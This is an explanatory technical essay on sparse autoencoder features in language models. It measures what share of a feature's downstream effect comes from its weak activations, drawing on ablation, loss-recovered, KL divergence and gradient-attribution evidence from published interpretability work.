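# How much of a dictionary feature's downstream effect comes from its weak activations

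## Weak activations and how their effect is measured

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split a language model's computation into parts that a person can understand. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers try to give it a short description, such as "text in Arabic script". The description tends to fit well when the feature activates strongly and less well when it activates weakly. Whether the poor fit matters depends on how much of the feature's effect on the model comes from weak activations. Counting weak activations isn't enough to measure their share of the effect, because many weak activations may have less total effect than a few strong ones.

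### How an SAE represents one token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of numbers, x. The individual entries of x, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that the model stores more concepts in x than x has entries, and represents each concept as a direction involving many neurons. An SAE is a tool for finding these directions.

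Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely, A/1, has 4,096 features. An encoder computes the activations:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

A decoder turns them back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here W_e and W_d are learned matrices, b_e and b_d are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector f holds one activation per feature, a number that says how strongly the feature fires on this token. Column i of W_d is the direction d_i that belongs to feature i, and Bricken and colleagues fixed its length at one. Training minimises the average, over billions of vectors x, of

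‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared error term trains the SAE to reconstruct x accurately. The sum of activations, weighted by λ, is an L1 penalty that drives most activations to exactly zero. The penalty is proportional to the activation, with no fixed amount added when a feature fires, so this kind of SAE can keep many small activations as long as each one lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

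At the SAE's own layer, a feature's weak and strong activations differ only in the length of the vector the decoder adds to the reconstruction. For example, the Arabic feature in A/1 (number 3450) might have an activation of 6 on one token and 0.5 on another, to use made-up values. The decoder would add 6d for the first token and 0.5d for the second, where d is the feature's decoder direction, so the second vector would be a twelfth as long.

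*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines an SAE's L0 as the average number of features with a non-zero activation on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and all three had an L0 below 300. L0 counts an activation of 0.01 the same as an activation of 10, so it doesn't show how many of the active features were only weakly active.

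### What counts as weak

A weak activation is one above zero but below a stated cut-off. No natural boundary exists, and researchers have divided the range in different ways.

One option is to define weak activations as those below a fixed fraction of the feature's maximum. Bricken and colleagues split the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals when they had a person score features for interpretability. The drawback is that the maximum comes from a single token. A larger sample of text can only raise the maximum, and the cut-off rises with it.

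Weak activations can also be defined by a percentile of the feature's firings. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tried sampling from deciles, which divide the firings by activation strength into ten groups of equal size. The bottom decile always holds 10% of the firings, so the share counted as weak is the same for every feature.

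An absolute activation value also works for a single feature, but it does not transfer well to other features. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths of the decoder directions vary, so they had to multiply each raw activation by the length of its feature's direction to make activations comparable across features.

The share of a feature's activations that count as weak can depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 10 and fires 1,000 times in a sample, with 800 activations below 1, 150 between 1 and 5, and 50 above 5. Then 80% of its activations are weak if the cut-off is a tenth of the maximum, 10% if it is the bottom decile, and 95% if it is an absolute value of 5.

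Weak firing also differs from no firing. In a random sample of text, the Arabic feature in A/1 stays at exactly zero on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fires there instead. These are gaps in sensitivity, where the concept is present but the feature is off. Deleting the weak firings leaves such tokens unchanged, because the feature is already at zero there. Many interpretability tests separate only zero from nonzero activations. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, treat a description as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating contexts, which puts a barely active token in the same class as the most active one.

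The meaning of a zero activation also depends on the SAE's design. A TopK SAE, the kind that *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) starts from, keeps only the k highest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It may therefore remove a small positive signal that would count as a weak activation in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues.

### Ablation and clamping

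Researchers measure what a firing does by changing the activation and observing how the model's output changes. Ablation sets the activation to zero. Bricken and colleagues run a text through the model up to the layer in question, compute the feature's activation f_i on every token, replace x with x − f_i d_i, and run the rest of the model. They then record how the log-probability of each token changes.

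They subtract the feature's contribution from x itself, not from the reconstruction x̂, so that whatever part of x the SAE failed to capture is kept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gets the same vector by encoding x, setting the chosen features to zero, decoding, and adding back the original difference between x and x̂. Adding back the difference matters a great deal for weak activations, because otherwise the measured effect would include the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the loss of the feature, and that error could easily outweigh a contribution as small as 0.5d.

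The same work shows why an ablation needs a control. It ablated sets of features that it had linked to particular tasks and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size, with similar firing frequency and average strength. The targeted ablation lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. These drops reflect the effects of whole features, because the ablation removed strong and weak firings together.

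Some experiments replace the activation with an average instead of zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses both zero-ablation and mean-ablation, where the mean is the feature's average on the task. Measuring what weak activations contribute calls for zero-ablation, since mean-ablation would raise any activation below the mean.

Clamping means setting an activation to a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position, again leaving the unreconstructed part of x in place. When they clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. To get interesting results, they usually had to use values outside the feature's range on ordinary text. Such experiments are good evidence about what a direction represents in the model, but they provide little evidence about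 its effect at a twentieth of its maximum.

### Three outcomes

"Effect" can refer to at least three quantities. The one closest to the SAE is reconstruction error, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the model's vector and the SAE's version of it. It takes little compute and no further run of the model, but it doesn't measure effects beyond the SAE's layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about variance explained, a rescaled form of the same measure, and pairs it with the change in the language model's loss.

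The effect can also be measured further downstream, as the change in output probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so it registers a change whether the prediction became better or worse. Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention as the average KL divergence between the altered output and the normal one.

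The change in next-token loss shows whether predictions got better or worse. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In one example from Bricken and colleagues, ablating the Arabic feature worsened the prediction of every token in Arabic script and improved the prediction of a full stop. Such changes partly cancel when the loss is averaged over the text. A set of weak firings could therefore clearly change the output probabilities but barely change the mean loss.

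Most SAE papers report loss on a relative scale called loss recovered, which covers the whole dictionary:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with x̂ in place of x, and L_zero is its loss with zeros in place of x. If those were 3.00, 3.21 and 4.00 (invented numbers), the SAE would recover 79%. Bricken and colleagues report the same percentage for A/1, which means that swapping in the reconstruction raises the loss by 21% as much as zeroing the layer's activations does. A/5, a dictionary with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

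Loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline that counts as zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that zeroing the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, is so destructive that even a poor SAE scores well against it. Its own SAE with 16 million features scores 98.2% against this baseline. Loss recovered is still a standard metric. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses it as a core metric alongside L0, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) applies the same normalisation to KL divergence.

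Loss recovered pools all features at all activation strengths, so it cannot isolate the effect of one feature's weak activations. Bricken and colleagues advised caution about the 79%, partly because low activations might contain unrelated meanings. They suggested that one might define a feature's importance as its independent contribution to the loss, but said this idea faces significant conceptual problems.

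### Weak firings fit the description less well

The Arabic feature is the best-documented case. Its specificity is how often the described concept is present when the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues measured this with a score based on the Unicode characters of Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Among those tokens, the share in Arabic script is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5.

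About 25% of the feature's weakest activations fall on tokens that count as Arabic under the score. That is roughly 190 times the base rate, so these activations are far from random. Some of the other 75% may also be inside Arabic text, because the score counts characters shared by several scripts, such as punctuation, as non-Arabic. Either way, most of the feature's summed activation comes from Arabic text.

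Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in a far larger model, for concepts that can't be identified from a table of characters. They picked four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3 for how well the text matched the feature's description. It rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the description, and its ratings fell as activation weakened. Text that matched poorly often still had some connection to the concept. The bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

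These features were easy cases, and both groups say they chose them for that reason. Random samples show a similar but weaker pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a judge four texts on which a feature fires, all from the same activation decile, and one on which it does not, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Human judges averaged 65% over 56 features and 78% on the highest deciles. With language models as judges, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, but even in the bottom decile it was well above chance. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature with a sharper break, which fires inside Python documentation strings in its top seven deciles and in all sorts of contexts below them.

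Weak activations may match a feature's description poorly because they are noise, or because the model uses them for something the description omits. Low specificity also does not imply a small effect. Quirke and colleagues grouped features by interpretability score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and ablated one group at a time. The loss rose by nearly the same amount for every group except the two with the highest scores. They compared whole features, so the result may not apply to the weak range of a single feature, but it is a good reason to measure effect separately from specificity.

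### The question in exact form

Such a measurement needs a cut-off c, one of the three outcomes, and a body of text. The text matters as much as the other two. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE never fired in a 10-million-token sample of web text, against 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature's mix of weak and strong firings probably shifts with the corpus too. Once all three are specified, one can measure what fraction of the feature's total effect disappears when only its weak firings are removed.

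Write Y₀ for the average outcome with the feature untouched, Y_all for the outcome with every activation of the feature set to zero, and Y_weak for the outcome with only the activations between zero and c set to zero. The weak share of the effect is

(Y_weak − Y₀) / (Y_all − Y₀)

When the outcome is reconstruction error, the weak and strong shares add up to one, because each token is either weak or strong and the error on one token does not depend on the others. The shares may not add up to one when the outcome is output probabilities or loss in a model with several layers, because attention carries the effect of a change at one token to later tokens. With loss, a share can also exceed one or turn negative, because the denominator can come close to zero if the feature helps some predictions and hurts others.

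## Weighting activations by count, size or squared size

Directly measuring how much of a feature's downstream effect comes from its weak activations takes extra model runs for every feature. A rough estimate needs only a record of how often the feature fires at each strength. Depending on whether activations are weighted by count, size or squared size, the estimate for a single feature can range from nearly all of the effect to very little of it.

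### From a histogram to an expected value plot

A feature's activations are usually recorded in a histogram. To build one, researchers run the model on a sample of text and compute the feature's activation f on every token. They then divide the range from zero to the maximum into narrow bins of equal width and count the nonzero activations in each.

Multiplying the height of each bar by its activation turns the histogram into an expected value plot. A bar of 900 firings at 0.5 becomes 450, and a bar of 10 firings at 8 becomes 80. The new heights add up to the feature's total activation. Dividing that total by the number of tokens in the sample gives the average activation, or expected value. Tokens on which the feature is off add nothing to the total. If the bins are wide, adding up the actual activations in each bin is safer than using its midpoint, because firings in the lowest bin tend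 to crowd towards zero.

The plot comes from 2020 research on the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of these neurons, 3b:379, responds to arcs at a particular orientation. It fires in 11% of cases, usually very weakly, and the frequency of its positive activations falls exponentially as they get larger. Without seeing the activations, one researcher hand-sorted more than 800 images, drawn in equal numbers from each band of activation, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve and curves facing another way. Where the neuron fired strongly, the images were reliably curves. When the researchers weighted the labels by how common each activation was, strong firings were too rare to be visible on the chart. Weighting by activation as well made them visible, and curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the neuron's expected value.

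An exponential distribution is a convenient case for seeing how much the weighting matters. Suppose a unit's positive activations follow one with mean μ, and write t for the cut-off divided by μ. The weak shares are then

- by count: 1 − e^(−t)
- by activation: 1 − (1 + t)e^(−t)
- by squared activation: 1 − (1 + t + t²/2)e^(−t)

With the cut-off at the median (t ≈ 0.69), weak firings make up half of all firings but only 15% of the summed activation and 3% of the summed squares. SAE features may not follow this curve, so these figures are only an illustration.

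Bricken and colleagues made an expected value plot for the Arabic feature to judge how much its false positives at low activation matter. They used it to find that most of the summed activation comes from Arabic text. They give no percentage, but it should be above Arabic text's 81% share by count, because the non-Arabic firings are mainly weak and add less to the sum. This split is by type of text, so weak firings on Arabic text count towards the Arabic total. Adding up the bars below the cut-off in the same plot would give the weak share.

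Errors in the labels carry over into any split by content. In the curve study, a closer look at what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many images that the researcher had labelled as having none, so 55% may be too low. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues' automatic test for DNA sequences often disagreed with their DNA feature at low activations. In all but two of the disagreements they sampled, the feature was responding to real DNA text that the test was too strict to recognise, such as a sequence with a space in it.

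### One feature, three weak shares

Suppose a hypothetical feature fires 1,000 times in a sample: 900 times at 0.5, 90 times at 3 and 10 times at 8. Activations below 1 count as weak here. The activations sum to 450 + 270 + 80 = 800, and their squares sum to 225 + 810 + 640 = 1,675.

| Activation | Firings | Share of firings | Share of summed activation | Share of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
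| 0.5 | 900 | 90% | 56% | 13% |
| 3 | 90 | 9% | 34% | 48% |
| 8 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 38% |

All three weak shares are correct, but they measure different things. The count-weighted share, 90%, is the relevant one for monitoring. If an operator sets an alarm to go off whenever the feature fires, nine out of ten alarms will come from activations of 0.5, and each will take as much of the operator's time as an alarm at 8. If the tokens with activations of 0.5 don't contain the concept, the alarm is almost useless at that setting.

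The activation-weighted share of 56% is the appropriate measure for any effect that is linear in f, where a firing at 3 has six times the effect of a firing at 0.5. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly linear in f, though larger models may behave differently. The activation-weighted share also equals the weak firings' share of the L1 penalty that the feature adds in training.

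Weak activations make up 13% of the total when weighted by squared size. This figure approximates their share of the reduction in reconstruction error. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how the SAE sets its activations.

### What one firing is worth to the reconstruction

Let e = x − x̂ be the residual, the part of the model's vector that the SAE fails to reproduce. Setting one activation to zero takes fd out of the reconstruction, so the residual becomes e + fd. Since d has length one, the squared error changes by

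‖e + fd‖² − ‖e‖² = f² + 2f(e·d)

The dot product e·d measures how much of the residual lies along the feature's direction. If it is zero, removing the firing increases the squared error by exactly f², and the squared share is exact. This happens when the active features' activations are the ones that reconstruct x best, with no penalty on their size. Training a TopK SAE on squared error alone pushes it toward this condition.

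An L1 penalty changes the result because it pushes every activation below the value that would reconstruct x best. Take the optimal code for a given x, meaning the set of activations that minimises the squared error plus λ times their sum while the decoder stays fixed. At the optimum, a tiny change in any active f must leave this total unchanged, so its derivative with respect to f is zero:

−2(e·d) + λ = 0, which gives e·d = λ/2

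Substituting this into the first formula shows that removing the firing raises the squared error by f² + λf. Removing it also lowers the penalty by λf, so the training loss rises by f², however small f is.

The extra term λf matters most for weak firings. With λ = 1 in the invented example, removing a firing at 0.5 costs 0.75 where f² alone would suggest 0.25. Removing one at 8 costs 72 where f² would suggest 64. The weak group's share of the total goes up from 13% to 27%:

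(900 × 0.75) / (900 × 0.75 + 90 × 12 + 10 × 72) = 675 / 2,475

A larger λ would raise the share further, but never above 56%, because weak activations make up the same share of the λf term as of the summed activation. For an optimal code, the weak share of the reconstruction effect is therefore at least the squared share and at most the activation-weighted share.

Trained SAEs only approximate the optimal code, because the encoder computes every activation in a single pass. On some tokens it sets f too high, and e·d can then be negative. If e·d is −0.3, removing a firing at 8 would still raise the squared error by 59.2, but removing a firing at 0.5 would lower it by 0.05. Encoder errors of this size hardly change how much a strong firing reduces the squared error, but they can make a weak firing increase it. One can avoid assumptions about e·d by computing f² + 2f(e·d) on every token and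 adding up the results for weak and strong firings separately.

### The objection from the median firing

Robert Aizi's *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) argues from the count of activations that the paper's features are less specific than their names suggest. From the histogram for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Aizi estimated by eye that at least 90% of its activations, and perhaps 99%, are too weak for the description to fit well. Anthropic's automated rating classed the median text where the feature fires as irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi concluded that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

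He also explained when this would matter in practice. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum works whatever the weak firings represent. But shutting down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fires too much would not work, because the feature also fires on many things that aren't code errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss some real errors.

Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, described the features as "leaky" at low activation, meaning that they fire on irrelevant text and sometimes fire unexpectedly weakly on relevant text. From the published plots, he judged that one can only trust a feature above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and he noted that only a small fraction of firings are that strong. He also pointed out that a vague connection is enough for a text to score 1 on the 0-to-3 rating scale. Both critics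 read their values off a graph, so their numbers are rough.

The obvious response is to weight each activation by its size. Bricken and colleagues make the general argument that large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so interpreting them correctly matters most. Joseph Bloom, commenting on Burget's post, suggested that features with low activations might contribute little to the reconstruction and so might not be a problem in practice. He offered this as one possibility among several and thought a thorough study of removing them could help.

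Whether the reply works for the bridge feature depends on how much larger its strong firings are, on average, than its weak ones, which neither critic estimated. If 90% of firings are weak, the strong ones account for most of the summed activation only when their average is more than nine times the weak average. If 99% are weak, it has to be more than 99 times, which would require the weak firings to be very close to zero. The threshold is lower for squared activation, where the root mean square of the strong firings has to be more than three times that of the weak ones in the first case and about ten times in the second. In the invented example, the strong firings average 3.5, or seven times the weak average, so they account for most of the summed squares but not most of the summed activation.

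On Aizi's reading, the bridge feature's median activation is irrelevant to its description, so the feature would do well only if weighting reversed that result. The Arabic feature is little evidence that weighting would do so, because that feature does well even by plain count.

Even where the reply succeeds, it does not help with monitoring, because false alarms count regardless of activation strength. It also does not explain what the weak firings do. In the invented example they account for 56% of the summed activation, so a description that failed on all of them would leave more than half of any linear effect unexplained.

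### Evenly spaced samples hide rarity

How researchers pick examples can also give a misleading picture of the weak range. Bricken and colleagues drew the samples for their human scoring evenly from the 11 activation intervals, because many neurons look coherent in their strongest examples but mixed lower down. Sampling evenly gives weak firings more attention than a list of top examples would, but still far less than their share of all firings. The median interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. That median counts every interval equally, although the top one is nearly empty and the bottom one is crowded.

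In the invented example, each interval would be about 0.73 wide, and only the first, fifth and eleventh would contain any firings. Ten texts from each of these would make a sample of 30, with 20 from the two stronger groups. If the description fit all 20 of those and none of the 10 weak ones, it would appear to be right 67% of the time. But it would fit only 10% of the firings, which carry 44% of the summed activation and 87% of the summed squares.

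Deciles have the opposite drawback. Nine of the ten would contain only activations of 0.5, and all the firings at 3 and 8 would fall into the last. An average over deciles is therefore count-weighted, and it gives a reader few strong examples.

A simple remedy, which the curve researchers used, is to sample evenly across activation intervals and then multiply each interval's result by its share of the firings or of the summed activation. Even sampling provides enough strong examples to judge, and the reweighting restores the right proportions. As a smaller step, Aizi suggested that published feature browsers show, next to each group of examples, the fraction of firings it represents.

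### A few extreme tokens can dominate the sum

Weighting by size also makes the result sensitive to outliers. Language models produce very large ones, called massive activations, in a few entries of x at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined their effect on SAEs for ten language models. In the middle layers of these models, the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in x. The tokens responsible, which have very large vectors, made up only 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

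A feature that fires on such a token can have an activation far outside its normal range. Adding a single firing at 100 to the invented example leaves the weak group with 90% of the firings, but lowers its share of the summed activation from 56% to 50% and its share of the summed squares from 13% to 2%. That firing would also raise a cut-off set at a tenth of the maximum to 10. The firings at 3 and 8 would then count as weak, and the weak group would hold 89% of the summed activation.

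Delisle and Tan rank whole features without separating weak activations from strong ones, so any conclusion about how much of the effect comes from weak activations is an inference from their results. They do show directly that a large ablation effect can be misleading. Their TopK SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction from many features that each point only partly along it. The parts that point elsewhere cancel out, and removing one feature breaks the cancellation.

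In their simplest case, two features, each at an angle θ to the dominant direction, together reconstruct a vector of length a along it. Each has activation f = a/(2 cos θ). The reconstruction is perfect (e = 0), so removing either feature raises the squared error by f² = a²/(4 cos²θ). At 80 degrees this is about 8.3a², yet removing both features raises the error by only a². A feature's squared activation can therefore greatly exceed what the pair contributes.

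Features of this kind also depend on the training seed. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in an SAE trained from a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. A study of weak shares that selected features by ablation effect could therefore mostly measure these seed-dependent features. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty largely avoid this problem, because the penalty discourages building one direction out of several poorly aligned features. In the eight models that Delisle and Tan tested with this design, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds. An L1 SAE may still have a feature that points along the dominant direction and has a very large activation on a few tokens.

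Leaving out the first position of each text cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so for a model like that it makes more sense to exclude tokens by the length of x. In the related Qwen3-8B, dropping the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length reduced the share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. Computing a feature's weak share with and without such tokens would show whether a few of them determine the result.

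## Whether a larger activation has a larger effect

Weighting activations by size makes sense only if larger activations have larger effects. Templeton and colleagues assume this, writing that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. In a one-layer model the assumption is close to exact. In a deeper model, an activation's effect depends on both its size and how sensitive the later layers are to the feature at that token. Weak activations could therefore account for more or less of the total effect than their size suggests, depending on where in the text they occur.

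### The one-layer argument

The SAE of Bricken and colleagues reads the neurons of a one-layer model, and only three steps separate those neurons from the output. A matrix W_down maps them into the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the result, and a matrix W_unembed turns it into logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token. The first and last steps are multiplications by fixed matrices, so they preserve proportions. This allows the effect of a feature with direction d to be summarised in a list of logit weights, one per token:

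w = d W_down π L W_unembed

Here π removes the mean of the vector, and L is a fixed approximation to the rescaling. A firing with activation f adds about f·w_v to the logit of token v, so doubling the activation doubles the change.

Layer normalisation is the only nonlinear part of this path. It divides by the standard deviation of the vector, which differs from token to token. A firing at 3 where the standard deviation is 2 changes the logits about as much as a firing at 1.5 where it is 1. The smaller of two similar firings can therefore have the larger effect. For a firing at 0.5 to have a larger effect than one at 6, its standard deviation would have to be more than twelve times smaller.

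Bricken and colleagues list three ways logit weights could overstate a feature's effect. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the feature might fire only where other features make its tokens extremely unlikely, or the fixed approximation to layer normalisation might be poor. After ablating the Arabic feature, they concluded that none of these problems arises in practice. The first could still occur for weak firings, since a weight that matters at an activation of 6 may have no noticeable effect at 0.5.

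They are much more cautious about larger models. In a footnote they write that the claim follows from "a lot of conjectures and heuristic arguments", for example, that a transformer has many linear pathways. They say it must hold for small enough activations by continuity, but concede that they have no watertight argument.

If the later layers are smooth, a small enough firing on a given token has an effect proportional to its size. This continuity argument applies only to one token at a time, so a firing at 0.2 on one token may have a smaller effect than a firing at 0.1 on another. It also doesn't establish how small the firing must be.

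### Small removals in a deep model

A short derivation shows what else matters besides size. Write ℓ_v(x) for the logit of token v as a function of the layer's vector x, with the rest of the text held fixed. Removing a firing replaces x with x − fd. If f is small, the change in the logit is approximately

ℓ_v(x − fd) − ℓ_v(x) ≈ −f g_v, where g_v = d·∇ℓ_v(x)

The number g_v is the gradient of the logit along the feature's direction, or how fast the logit rises as the activation rises. It is nearly constant in the one-layer model, where it equals the logit weight, but in a deep model it depends on x and the surrounding text. The same rule applies to the next-token loss, with the gradient of the loss in place of g_v.

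KL divergence follows a different rule. A change in either direction makes it positive, so it has no term proportional to f. Let p_v be the model's original probability for token v, and Δ_v the change in its logit. The new probabilities are proportional to p_v e^(Δ_v), which gives

KL = log(Σ p_v e^(Δ_v)) − Σ p_v Δ_v

For small changes this is approximately half the variance of Δ_v across tokens, with each token weighted by p_v. Substituting Δ_v = −f g_v gives

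KL ≈ ½ f² Var_p(g)

The factor ½ Var_p(g) is the curvature term. It is zero if the feature raises every logit by the same amount, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Halving a small activation quarters the KL divergence it causes.

If the model is equally sensitive at weak and strong firings, the weak firings' share of the change in a logit equals their share of the total activation, and their share of the KL divergence equals their share of the total squared activation. For the invented feature with firings at 0.5, 3 and 8, these shares are 56% and 13%. They fall to 39% and 4% if the gradients at the weak firings are half as large as at the strong ones, and rise to 72% and 38% if the gradients are twice as large.

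### Saturation, thresholds and normalisation

Both approximations can fail when an activation is large enough to change the gradient itself. One common reason is saturation. Suppose that without the invented feature the correct next token has a probability of 50%, and that each unit of activation adds 1 to its logit. The feature then has these effects:

| Activation | Firings | Reduction in loss per firing | KL divergence per firing |
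|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A firing at 8 is sixteen times as large as one at 0.5 but reduces the loss only about three times as much, because the token already has a probability of 95% at an activation of 3, which leaves little loss to remove. The weak firings account for 75% of the loss reduction and 34% of the KL divergence, well above the 56% and 13% from the local formulas. The example is biased towards weak firings because it assumes that the feature always favours the correct token. A weak firing on unrelated text may favour a wrong token and raise the loss.

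Thresholds in later layers can have the opposite effect. A later ReLU neuron might stay at zero until the feature contributes more than 1. Removing a firing at 0.5 then doesn't change the neuron's output, so the weak share of the effect through that neuron is zero. The gradient formula overestimates the effect of strong firings here. At an activation of 3, the neuron's output is 2, but the formula predicts that removing the firing will lower it by 3. On another token, other features might already bring the neuron to its threshold, and a firing at 0.5 would then raise its output by the full 0.5.

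*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an extreme case in a toy model whose output passes through a ReLU. One dictionary direction pointed roughly opposite to its matched true feature. Turning it up pushed the output into the range that the ReLU sets to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so a weak activation below a threshold would usually have a very small effect rather than none.

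Normalisation limits the effect of a large activation. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to d. After rescaling to length one, the feature's part of the vector has length f/√(100 + f²). This is 0.05 at an activation of 0.5, 0.62 at 8, and 0.99 at 80, which is ten times this feature's maximum. Proportional growth would give 0.80 at 8 and 8 at 80. A large activation also shrinks the rest of the vector, so part of its effect comes from weakening other features.

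### How well the gradient predicts ablation

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests the gradient formula on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. The prompts come from tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers, and the outcome is the log-probability of the correct answer. For very small pushes along a feature's direction, the predicted and measured effects were almost identical for all 380 feature-task pairs.

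Ablating a feature is a larger change, but the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of ablations that had any effect. It predicted the size of the effect less reliably in the two Gemma models, where the correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.60 and 0.57, compared with 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also added larger amounts of each direction at the last token of the prompt. When they added an amount equal to the feature's maximum activation, the measured response differed from the gradient formula's prediction by more than half for 4% to 24% of features, depending on the model and how they chose the features. At five times the maximum, this rose to between 39% and 74%. Weak firings are far below the maximum, so the formula should be most accurate for them. This is an extrapolation, because the paper doesn't split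 its results by activation.

If the formula works for weak firings, their share of the effect depends on whether the gradient is the same when the feature fires weakly as when it fires strongly. The same paper has indirect evidence on this. At each token position, the average of f·g over prompts equals the average activation times the average gradient, plus the covariance of the two. Activations alone capture just the first term. Summed over positions, the covariance was larger than the first term for 52% of feature–task pairs in GPT-2, 34% and 39% in the Gemma models, and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. It reversed the sign of the predicted effect in 4% to 26% of pairs.

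These percentages probably overstate the problem for weak firings. The averages include prompts where the feature is off, so some of the covariance reflects the difference between firing and not firing. Many of the estimates are also noisy, and the covariance was statistically distinguishable from zero for only 115 of 743 pairs. Still, the evidence is enough to make it unsafe to assume a constant gradient by default.

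In one example, the paper compares the effect of ablating a single Gemma-2-9B feature on three prompts about national languages. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablation removed vectors with a combined length of 24 and raised the log-probability of the answer by 0.20 standardised units. On a prompt about Italy, it removed a length of 18, three quarters as much, but the effect was 0.017, about a twelfth as large. On a prompt about Lebanon, it removed a length of only 15, but the effect was larger than for Italy, at 0.045. The gradient formula came within about 12% of each result, so the gradient and the size of the edit together explain nearly all of the variation, and saturation and thresholds contributed little.

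That comparison covers one feature at different strengths, which is rare in this literature, but it is small. The lengths combine firings at several positions, the answer differs between prompts, and the researchers picked the example after seeing their overall results. The example shows that a smaller removal can have a larger effect, but not how often this happens.

### Rankings by activation, attribution and ablation

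The best-known evidence that a feature's activation is a poor guide to its effect comes from Templeton and colleagues. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the incomplete sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it, the model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, to California, to Sacramento. They ranked the active features in three ways, using the SAE with about one million features, which was trained on the residual stream halfway through the model.

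One ranking used activation strength. Another used attribution, which is the activation times the gradient along the feature's direction. The researchers took the gradient of the logit for "Sacramento" minus the logit for "Albany", the model's most likely wrong capital. The last ranking used the change in this logit difference when the researchers ablated each active feature at one token position at a time.

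Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, and the California feature ranked 97th. Across the paper's worked examples, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

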